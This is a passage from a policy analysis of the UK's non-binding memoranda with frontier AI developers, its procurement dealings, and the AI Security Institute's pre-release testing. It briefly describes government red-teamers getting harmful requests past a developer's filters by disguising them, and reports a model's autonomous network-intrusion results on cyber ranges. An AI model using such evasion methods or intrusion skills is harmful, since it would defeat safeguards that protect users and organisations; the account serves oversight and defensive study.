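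Outsiders can read the four published memoranda but not the Google Cloud agreement, which therefore fails the simplest test of a safety term. Publishing the terms is a modest achievement, but governments don't always manage it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that when leading developers agreed at the White House in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, the administration planned to keep it private.

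### What the companies did not promise

None of the four companies set a deadline for giving AISI a working model before launch. Google DeepMind could therefore hand over a model the evening before release and still claim to have kept its word. A developer could give AISI a more useful right by promising it a working model at least four weeks before launch.

No company agreed in the memoranda to hold back a model under stated conditions. Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google had all made such a promise at the 2024 Seoul summit, and DSIT could have asked them to repeat it in a single sentence. The memoranda don't mention the Seoul commitments.

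Anthropic and OpenAI both agree to work with the government to mitigate risks, which is the closest the memoranda come to a duty to fix what testers find. The memoranda don't specify who decides whether a flaw is serious, or whether the company must repair it before launch. A stronger term would require the company to repair serious flaws before launch, or at least to tell AISI in writing why it chose not to.

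The memoranda also contain no security standard for model weights. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so an ally that helps a company find flaws in its model has an interest in how well the company guards it. Google DeepMind's memorandum requires compliance with privacy law and a separate agreement before the parties process personal data. These terms protect British citizens' records but do not address theft of the model.

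Finally, the memoranda set no consequences for a breach. A voluntary agreement can't provide for damages, but it could require a meeting between ministers and the chief executive, or a public statement that the company had failed to cooperate. It could also require a yearly report. DSIT secured none of these. In March 2026 an MP or peer asked whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives examples of joint work and refers the questioner to the published texts, but identifies no agreed targets.

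### Why the memoranda exclude procurement

All four memoranda contain wording that separates them from government purchasing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's each state that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing doesn't commit the government to buy from the company or prevent it from doing so. Google DeepMind's states more clearly that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates when they compete for government work.

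British procurement law gives officials good reasons to include this clause. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body must treat suppliers alike unless a difference between them justifies doing otherwise, and a supplier harmed by a breach can sue. If early talks give one supplier an unfair advantage that the public body can't remove, the body must exclude that supplier from the competition. The clause therefore helps protect the company too, although a court would consider what happened as well as the wording.

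Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that public bodies regularly failed to talk to suppliers early, historically because they feared a later legal challenge. The Act lets them publish a notice of such talks, and they published more than 4,500 in its first six months. A memorandum with a disclaimer is another way to start talks while limiting the legal risk.

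A binding exchange could also amount to a public contract if the government owed a company something valuable in return for its services. The government would then normally have to let other companies compete for it. The spokesperson who answered The Stack said the Google Cloud partnership "sits outside of the Procurement Act". A government source had told the Guardian that there was no public tender because no money was changing hands (Kirkwood, 2025, *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*).

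Google DeepMind's memorandum goes further than the others by addressing conflicts of interest. The parties state that they don't intend to do anything that could create an "organisational conflict of interest" in a future procurement. This can arise when a company helps a department decide what it needs and then bids to supply it. That is a real risk here because, under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind's engineers may help government teams while the company develops a Gemini offer for departments. The clause doesn't cover DSIT's own conflict in courting these companies as investors and suppliers while its institute tested their models.

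Because the memoranda exclude procurement, the government can't offer its business in return for safety terms. Officials can't properly tell OpenAI that giving AISI earlier access will improve its chances of winning a contract. They can put a safety requirement in a tender, where it applies to every bidder, but in a memorandum they have to rely on other things they can offer, such as expertise and endorsement.

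Ministers have been less careful than the drafters. In the Google Cloud speech, Kyle asked technology companies for their best ideas, technology and price, and told them that "in return, you'll get access to the biggest client in the country". In a December 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025), another minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the partnership as "introducing Google as a major supplier". The Stack found that Google had won £1 million of work under one version of the government's framework for buying cloud services, compared with £365 million for Amazon, so a visible partnership was valuable to Google even without a guaranteed sale. The government can reasonably argue that helping a small supplier challenge a dominant one increases competition. But it offered Google a better position in the public market and asked in return for training and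 technical help rather than any safety term.

### The case for a non-binding text, and the case against

The best argument for memoranda is that the alternative in 2025 was probably no agreement. A developer's lawyers would spend months on a binding testing clause, and might reduce it to what the company was certain it could deliver. By then the models would have changed. A clause written in February 2025 might have specified tests for chatbots, but by summer 2026 AISI also had to worry about agents that worked unsupervised for days.

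A loosely worded memorandum also leaves the government free to change its mind and deal with another developer. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out that Britain can still accept a deal on Claude if Anthropic offers one.

Supporters can also cite Narayan's March 2026 answer, in which he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both addressed dozens of the flaws AISI found before they released their models. This is good evidence that voluntary cooperation can improve safety, but weaker evidence for the memoranda, because AISI was already working with the companies before they signed.

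Critics think the government gave away credibility for very little. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called OpenAI's agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted assurances about which public data the company could use (Computing, *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*). A DSIT spokesperson replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. That assurance was useful, but the memorandum contains nothing like it. The data clause in Google DeepMind's memorandum five months later may have been a response to this criticism.

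Kirkwood objects to the informality, which she thinks lets American companies embed their products in public services without proper scrutiny. The Guardian compared the Google Cloud deal to the government's dealings with the data company Palantir, which began work for the health service in 2020 for £1 and won a £330 million contract in 2023. The comparison shows why a company might want to help a government for free, but it doesn't prove that the early work secured the later contract, which Palantir won in a competition.

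The arguments from speed and flexibility explain why the memoranda have no penalties, but not why the promises are so vague. A non-binding text can still be specific. The Seoul commitments, for example, had a deadline. DSIT had also obtained a more definite promise from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of AI. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), the institute agreed to give the department's policy team information on request, subject to the law. If OpenAI had promised to answer AISI's questions about a new model, that promise would have been no more binding than the rest of its memorandum, but Parliament could have asked every few months whether OpenAI had kept it.

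Vague promises also depend heavily on the people who made them. Kendall left the government in July 2026 (Young 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). By August, Hassabis had become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. The agreement has more than two years left, and their successors have to decide what "priority technical access" was supposed to mean.

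## What the UK memoranda led to

Seven months after DSIT signed its memorandum with OpenAI, it had not run any trials under it. Valliance, a consultancy that calls itself "AI-native", had sent the department a freedom of information request. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance asked how many projects had got past the experimental stage, what problems the government was tackling first and when people could expect any benefit. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* quotes the department's reply that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". Valliance probably gains if organisations adopt AI faster, but the statement that there were no trials came from the department.

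The answer covers only one department and only trials under the memorandum, which is less than the headlines suggested. In response to the criticism, the government pointed to the Ministry of Justice, where staff use ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that 2,500 of the ministry's civil servants would get the business version. The answer and the government's response can both be true if the ministry arranged its licences separately, but then the licences don't show that the memorandum achieved anything. If the memorandum did help OpenAI win the ministry's business, it's harder to believe that the government kept these agreements apart from procurement.

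The sums are small either way. At an illustrative £500 a year each, 2,500 licences would bring OpenAI £1.25 million a year, or about 0.004% of its expected revenue for 2026. OpenAI also began letting British business customers store their data in the UK that October, which is a modest security term. But it offered this to private companies as well as the ministry, and had already done the same in the EU and parts of Asia, so it would probably have offered UK storage anyway.

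### Stargate UK

OpenAI's biggest British promise was Stargate UK, a data centre project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described the project as following from the memorandum. It was published on 16 September, just before Donald Trump's state visit. Nscale, a British data centre company, would install Nvidia's chips at several sites, including Cobalt Park in North Tyneside. OpenAI would run its models on them for customers who needed the work to stay under British jurisdiction, such as critical public services and banks.

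This might have given the government better security terms, because a frontier model would have been running on computers within reach of UK courts. But OpenAI agreed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, meaning that it would consider renting them.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* explains that the regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. When OpenAI announced the project, British electricity was already expensive and the argument over training AI on copyrighted work was already under way. Bloomberg also reported that the company was cutting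 its spending plans before selling shares to the public, which may explain the timing better.

The Guardian then investigated how the deal had come about and found that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that official records showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia met the regional authority only in February 2026, five months after the announcement. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but not whether they had met any officials there. Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the government had hurriedly pushed the two companies together because it needed something big to announce during Trump's visit. The records are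 stronger evidence than the sources, who may have wanted to shift the blame, but the two are consistent.

The £30 billion in potential investment that ministers had cited for the area was also uncertain. AInauten's *OpenAI’s apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment* reports that £10 billion of this was the investment firm Blackstone's money for a separate data centre, and the other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, with no committed partner. The government had already announced Blackstone's £10 billion in September 2024, ten months before OpenAI signed its memorandum.

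OpenAI had announced no restart by early December 2026, and its main British partner, Nscale, was also having difficulties. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reported that Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had left a data centre deal with Nscale. The deal was for a £2 billion site at Loughton in Essex, where grid power has been delayed until the 2030s. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale says it remains committed to the site. Loughton was not OpenAI's project, but if Nscale can't get power or keep a customer as large as Microsoft there, it will struggle to build for OpenAI elsewhere.

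The pause also shows that OpenAI had the better bargaining position. It had built nothing that it would lose by leaving, so it could set conditions on British energy and copyright policy for coming back. The government had no promise it could enforce in response.

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

Anthropic's memorandum has a clearer result. In January 2026 DSIT chose the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for jobseekers. The assistant runs on Claude, and Anthropic calls it one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum.

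On 25 March 2025, forty days after the signing, the department announced a competition in a notice to potential bidders, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (DSIT, 2025). It was open to companies with their own large language models, while consultancies and software integrators would need to join another bidder. The pilot's estimated value was £0, but the department hoped it would lead to "national-level procurements". A company that ran the pilot unpaid would therefore be well placed to compete for much larger contracts.

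The formal tender, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed on 18 August and closed on 12 September. Its value of £0 was below the threshold for the full procurement rules, but the department still ran an open competition. The winner would work from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. According to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, ministers wanted the labs to lend AI specialists for six to twelve months, while the government kept ownership of the product and aimed for a national rollout from late 2027.

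The memorandum may have given Anthropic a head start. The March notice describes an earlier phase of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors", in which officials learned what the technology could do. Of the four developers, only Anthropic had signed a memorandum by then, so it may well have helped shape the officials' idea of what to ask for. But OpenAI and Cohere had both signed theirs by the time bidding opened. The public can't judge how close the contest was, because as of March 2026 DSIT had posted only those two notices in the procurement record, with no award notice.

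The contract isn't public either, but a minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the general terms for such pilots in a February 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). Suppliers must comply with data protection law, the government keeps the intellectual property, and contracts have break clauses. Officials will expand a pilot only if it brings measurable benefits to users. These are sensible terms for a buyer, though the first only restates the law. Ownership and break clauses protect the government from being stuck with a supplier, but none of the terms covers how Anthropic trains, tests or releases Claude. Anthropic says its work with AISI informs how it deploys Claude in the public sector, but that work started before the contract and does not depend on it.

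The government spends money even on a free pilot. In January 2026, DSIT awarded another supplier, Mthree, £99,000 for two months of cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative" (DSIT, 2026), on top of whatever it spent on its own staff.

The assistant's progress since then is unclear. At the January announcement, the government expected a pilot to begin later in the year, according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*. But on 16 March Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, told MPs that the pilot was already running and "will be concluding soon", after which officials would evaluate it (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). The government may have been referring to a public trial in January, and Murray to a smaller one. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* for January to March doesn't mention the assistant. The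 government does not appear to have published an evaluation or a decision on the rollout, and DSIT, which chose Anthropic, no longer exists.

Civil servants at the Government Digital Service built a separate product, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots. By July 2026 the Government Digital Service had launched it in the GOV.UK app. It also uses Anthropic's models, though earlier versions used OpenAI's. Lloyd said in October 2025 that the team chose models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025)).

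That change of model is better evidence of British bargaining power than the assistant itself. The team owned the software around the model, so it could replace one developer's model with another's. Neither developer's memorandum seems to have mattered much, since OpenAI had signed one too. A buyer that can switch like this could favour whichever developer has better security or safety practices, but only while the leading models are about equally good at the job.

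In a 2026 letter, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to Matt Clifford taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which recommended the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method behind the GOV.UK tender. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the choice of Anthropic. But the company can now draw on someone who knows how the government thinks about such deals, which should help it in the next negotiation.

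### Google's free help

The Google Cloud agreement of July 2025 caused a bigger row than either of these. Campaigners told the Guardian that the government was being "dangerously naive" in accepting training and technical help from Google without a tender. Some accused the government of handing public data to an American company. The Stack looked into that charge and thought it unfounded. That seems right, because the agreement included no contract for Google to hold new data.

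The better objection is about lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving has become too expensive. If Google trains a department's staff on its cloud, they will tend to choose Google's tools when they replace an old system. Their programmers will then write software that relies on Google's databases and security controls, and would have to rewrite much of it to move elsewhere. When the contract comes up for renewal, the department's alternatives are poor, so Google can raise the price.

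Kyle complained about this problem in the speech announcing the agreement. He said public bodies had found it impossible to leave their old suppliers, whose prices rose every year while data sat "locked up" on "archaic servers". Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* reports these remarks alongside his praise for Google. Modern cloud services are easier to leave than a 1990s mainframe, but a department can still become dependent on them.

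Ministers' main reply was that Google would have to compete for any later contract under the Procurement Act, and that a stronger Google would increase competition. The sales figures support the argument about competition. Google's share of the government's cloud purchasing framework was already tiny under the previous version, when Amazon won £527 million of central government work and Google won £7 million. A government that depends this heavily on Amazon would gain from a credible second supplier, but choosing Google would do less to protect it against Washington, since both companies are American.

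Google has a commercial reason to work for free. Computer Weekly reports that Google Cloud's public contracts have been worth at least £11.1 million since 2023, when it set up a British public-sector division. Kyle put the public sector's yearly technology bill at £21 billion. If free training and advice moved 0.1% of that spending to Google, it would receive £21 million a year, nearly twice that minimum. The Stack found that the training consists mostly of voluntary online courses on a platform that was already free, so it costs Google little.

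Another large opportunity for suppliers may come around the end of 2026, when the government hopes to agree a single central cloud contract for all departments (Trendall, 2026, *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*). A supplier that departments already know should find it easier to win work through that contract.

The most concrete product of the government's work with Google is Extract, a tool based on Google's Gemini model that turns old planning documents and maps into usable data. Councils were due to get it from May 2026, and Trendall reports that the rollout was continuing in July. But Kyle was already praising Extract when he announced the cloud agreement, five months before the Google DeepMind memorandum, so the tool can't be attributed to either agreement.

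### Was it market access for investment?

The table separates what each side has actually handed over from what remains a promise, and from what was planned or available anyway.

| | Government gave | Government received | Still a promise | Already planned or available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsement; licences at one ministry; growth-zone status for Cobalt Park | A chat assistant for ministry staff | Up to 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later (paused) | Blackstone's £10 billion; local data storage of the kind offered elsewhere |
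| Anthropic | A leading place in a national project; staff time; £99,000 of supporting work | Engineers' time; ownership of the assistant | National rollout from late 2027 | AISI's testing of Claude |
| Google | "Strategic partner" status | Online training; technical advice | Up to 100,000 people trained by 2030; possible investment | Free courses; Extract |

Most of the evidence for calling this an exchange of market access for investment concerns OpenAI. The company linked Stargate UK to its memorandum, and the government gave Cobalt Park special planning status during Trump's visit. Kyle said the partnership with Google "could see" the company invest hundreds of millions of pounds in public-sector technology. But no published figure shows that any of the three companies has spent money on a British data centre because of a memorandum.

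The government also had limited market access to offer. Britain has no frontier AI law that would keep these companies out, and OpenAI already counted the UK among its top five markets for paid subscribers and for API developers. The government could offer only a better position in the public sector, and it didn't preserve even that for OpenAI, since GOV.UK Chat stopped using the company's models.

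The companies mostly gave free work in return for a better chance at later sales. The government got some engineering and training without paying, and the companies got publicity and useful contacts. Both sides could also announce large future benefits while giving up almost nothing. The arrangement could still be a good deal for the taxpayer if officials can leave after a pilot, as the break clauses and the change of model in GOV.UK Chat suggest they sometimes can. The memoranda have produced no new safety commitments, and there is no public sign that ministers asked for any.

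The UK government may soon have a better opportunity to win safety terms. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that, after a year of small AI projects, officials found departments duplicating each other's work and struggling to expand their pilots, and decided to concentrate on fewer, larger projects. A large contract gives the government a significant sum to withhold, and in a tender it can demand the same safety and security terms from every bidder. It hasn't done much to prepare its buyers for this. It dropped its plan for separate guidance on buying AI responsibly and chose to put the material on a general website, and its digital sourcing strategy, due in March 2026, was still under review in July.

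## How the UK gets to test models, and what the tests change

AISI was testing frontier models more than a year before the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed its first memorandum with a developer. This testing bears more directly on safety than anything else Britain has obtained from the companies, and no law required them to allow it. By the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). That is roughly one a month since it opened in November 2023.

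### How a test runs

AISI needs a developer's permission to test its models. Emran Mian, then the department's top civil servant, wrote in the annual report that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The government doesn't appear to have published the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a company must give AISI notice before a launch, or how much.

The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers, and AISI's software sends it tasks through an API. This is enough to measure what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but testers need more access to find out what a skilled attacker could do. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models without some of their safeguards, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models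 it uses as safety monitors. Testers can use that reasoning, which a criminal would not see, to work out why an attack failed and improve the next one.

The developer also decides how long the testers get. A short test can make a model look weaker than it is, because these models tend to get further when they can work for longer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's results were still improving at the limit the testers had set.

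AISI shares its findings with the companies, national security officials and its counterparts abroad, according to the UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). It also publishes some results on its blog, including an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted on 28 September 2026. The developer then chooses what to fix. AISI doesn't pass or fail models, and companies don't need its approval to launch them.

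### What developers fixed

Officials have published little about what the companies did with these findings. In the annual report, Mian gave the number of models AISI had tested but not the number of flaws developers had fixed. The department's only indicator for its work on trustworthy technology was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content online, which frontier testing hardly affects. Narayan gave Parliament a figure of dozens of flaws in March 2026, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

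The developers' own accounts are more informative. OpenAI wrote in its September 2025 post that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led it to change its software and others to retrain its filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published the same month, describes how government testers got harmful requests past the company's filters by disguising them, and how the company then redesigned its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

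Both companies wanted to look diligent, but they also admitted that their safeguards had failed and described fairly specific changes. It's harder to know whether they would have made the same changes without AISI. Each employs its own testers and works with private ones. These testers might have found the same flaws later, but an attacker could have used some of them first.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Developers can evidently make safeguards much harder to beat, though the comparison doesn't show how much the institute contributed.

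### The Mythos evaluation

The best-documented test AISI ran in 2026 was of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had early access to the model. AISI could also compare it directly with older models, because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

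Each of these challenges tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

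Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so AISI could conclude little about the model's skill with the equipment itself.

The ranges were easier than most real targets because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against good defences.

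A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

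It isn't clear that the tests changed Mythos. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model when it announced it, and AISI's published evaluation doesn't mention any fixes. The tests mainly changed what other people knew. Until then, banks and ministries had to rely on Anthropic's word that the model was dangerous, which a sceptic could dismiss as advertising. AISI gave them an independent measurement and advised them to take basic security measures, such as installing updates and controlling who can log in.

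Such a warning is useful for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An early test of a closed model may therefore give British organisations about half a year to prepare before criminals can run a similar model themselves.

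### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

AISI doesn't always get a model before the public does. On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, without publishing a safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that it hadn't published one because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. When Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI had evaluated the model, Google didn't answer, though it had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

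Google published a short safety document 22 days after the release and a longer one on 28 April. The second mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The company eventually said it had not shared the model with AISI until after the release.

In an open letter published by PauseAI in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They argued that a company must keep its promises for any model the public can use, even one it calls experimental. This seems right, since the label didn't limit what people could do with DeepMind's model.

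The wording of the Seoul commitments gives Google a partial defence. Under the passages that PauseAI quotes in the letter, companies should involve independent evaluators "as appropriate" and disclose how governments are involved in testing, "if at all". A company could therefore have released a model before AISI saw it without breaking the commitments, provided it told the public. Google took months to tell the public, which is a clearer breach than giving AISI late access. The Bletchley pledge of 2023 was firmer about testing before release.

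Ministers had an opportunity to press Google. On 7 July 2025, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories to stand by the Seoul commitments and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with Google DeepMind. Two days later, Kyle announced the Google Cloud partnership. There is no public sign that ministers tried to make the partnership depend on earlier access to Google's models.

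Google DeepMind then promised "priority technical access" in December. The dispute may explain why it did so, but the promise has no deadline, so it doesn't clearly rule out another late handover.

### Why developers let AISI in

The memoranda don't seem to secure AISI's access. Isaac and Larter say Google DeepMind began testing work with AISI two years before signing its memorandum. AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before either company had signed one. Both had signed by September 2026, but after a request from the White House, AISI lost access to their new models for 17 days.

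Purchasing doesn't explain the access either. Anthropic was working on the GOV.UK assistant when Kelly reported that the company had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model. Officials could have written a testing clause into that contract, but the terms ministers have described for such pilots don't include one.

AISI's expertise is much more consistent with the dates. The UK government (2025) called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes joint research with Anthropic and AISI's free evaluation tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other governments' institutes and independent evaluators already use its testing software, Inspect. A developer that works with AISI gets free help from people who have compared its product with its rivals'.

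Publicity is probably another reason companies agree to tests. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was unusually powerful, and AISI's test results supported that claim. But a company with an unimpressive or badly protected model has less to gain from a public test, and governments may need tests most in those cases.

Competition between developers can also outweigh both attractions. PauseAI considers Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably the most capable model available at its release. Google has not said why AISI got the model late, but waiting for a test could have reduced that lead.

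AISI's advantage could also shrink. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They want it to rely less on testing models before release, and to do more to build a British industry of private evaluators and research ways to verify what AI agents do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, an American non-profit, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that American regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

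OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on agreed subjects. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

An evaluator with an employee's access can check things that a pre-release test will miss. For example, a company may let its own engineers use a powerful model long before customers can buy it, and the evaluator can check how well the company supervises the model during that time. But AISI has classified knowledge and works for a government that would have to deal with an attack, so the two kinds of testing are more useful together than alone.

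The private arrangements are also more open in one way. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly who can redact what, but AISI and the developers have not published equivalent terms for AISI's tests. Still, the redactions may not always be narrow. On 30 November Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

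Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't send its examiners home, and the regulator can act on what they find. METR is in the building because Anthropic invited it. Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check developers' work and could be "embedded within the AI labs". To work inside a lab, AISI's staff would need either an invitation like METR's or a legal right to be there.

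### A legal right to test

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for a law in November 2026. It found that because companies cooperate only by choice, AISI can't count on seeing a new model before launch or hearing about incidents, and nobody has to act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of the first problem. A law would also treat rivals alike, whereas under the voluntary system a company that waits for AISI can fall behind one that doesn't.

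If Parliament banned companies from offering a frontier model in Britain until AISI had had it for four weeks, and fined those that broke the rule, Google DeepMind would probably be affected most, because its head office is in London. Anthropic and OpenAI could launch in the US on schedule and in Britain a month later. AISI would get the model before British customers but after American ones, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could do so from abroad. To get testing before any public release, Parliament would have to apply the rule to a model's first release anywhere in the world, which would be harder to enforce against a company in San Francisco.

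Opponents of a law worry that it would reduce cooperation. OpenAI gave AISI unfinished safeguards and the reasoning of its monitoring models, which would be difficult to define in a statute. A company that had to comply might send only what the law listed, and send it through its lawyers. This is a good reason to keep the voluntary arrangements, but it doesn't rule out adding a legal minimum, because companies that want AISI's help would still have a reason to offer more.

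Capacity is a more practical problem. AISI has just over 100 technical staff and a budget of £240 million for the four years to March 2030, or about £60 million a year. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million, but the government is splitting that between frontier testing, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A law that made AISI test every new model would soon overwhelm it, so any duty to test would have to cover only the most capable ones.

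A government that can demand access to dangerous models also has to handle them safely. In 2026 AISI reported an incident in its own cyber testing, and on 1 October it announced changes to the security of its evaluations. AISI was right to disclose both, but companies could reasonably ask about them before handing over a model without its safeguards.

A test can find a danger but can't prove there are no others. AISI told Burnham in its November letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These limits make a right to test less valuable unless somebody can also stop a release when the results are bad.

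A narrow law still looks worthwhile. It would have given AISI a right to see Gemini 2.5 Pro before British users did, and would have put little burden on Google if AISI had kept to a deadline. It would help much less with a model that its developer launched elsewhere first, or one that the US government had told the developer to withhold.

The government had not proposed such a law by early December 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) instead offers companies AISI's help with evaluating their models. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He has proposed four principles for it, including independent checks on developers.

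In the same announcement, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would set tougher rules for data centres, IT contractors and essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not give AISI a right to test models. The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its response to the proposal for a testing power should come by about 18 January 2027.

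## The AI terms of the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

An agreement with the US, where most frontier developers are based, could in principle do more for AISI than any memorandum with a company. Britain and the US signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. In *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business counted 27 commitments in the agreement.

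In the signed text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the governments mostly "intend to collaborate" on AI, which is weaker than a commitment. They list eight areas of work. Several, including joint research on cancer, models for space missions and training for workers, have little to do with frontier safety.

### What the AI provisions could do

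The provision on exports is about trade. The governments want to promote American and British AI abroad and offer "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". American companies would benefit most, because Britain designs chips but makes none of the most advanced ones, and its leading AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet. A weak safety argument for the provision is that a country buying American models gets products whose developers usually let AISI test them.

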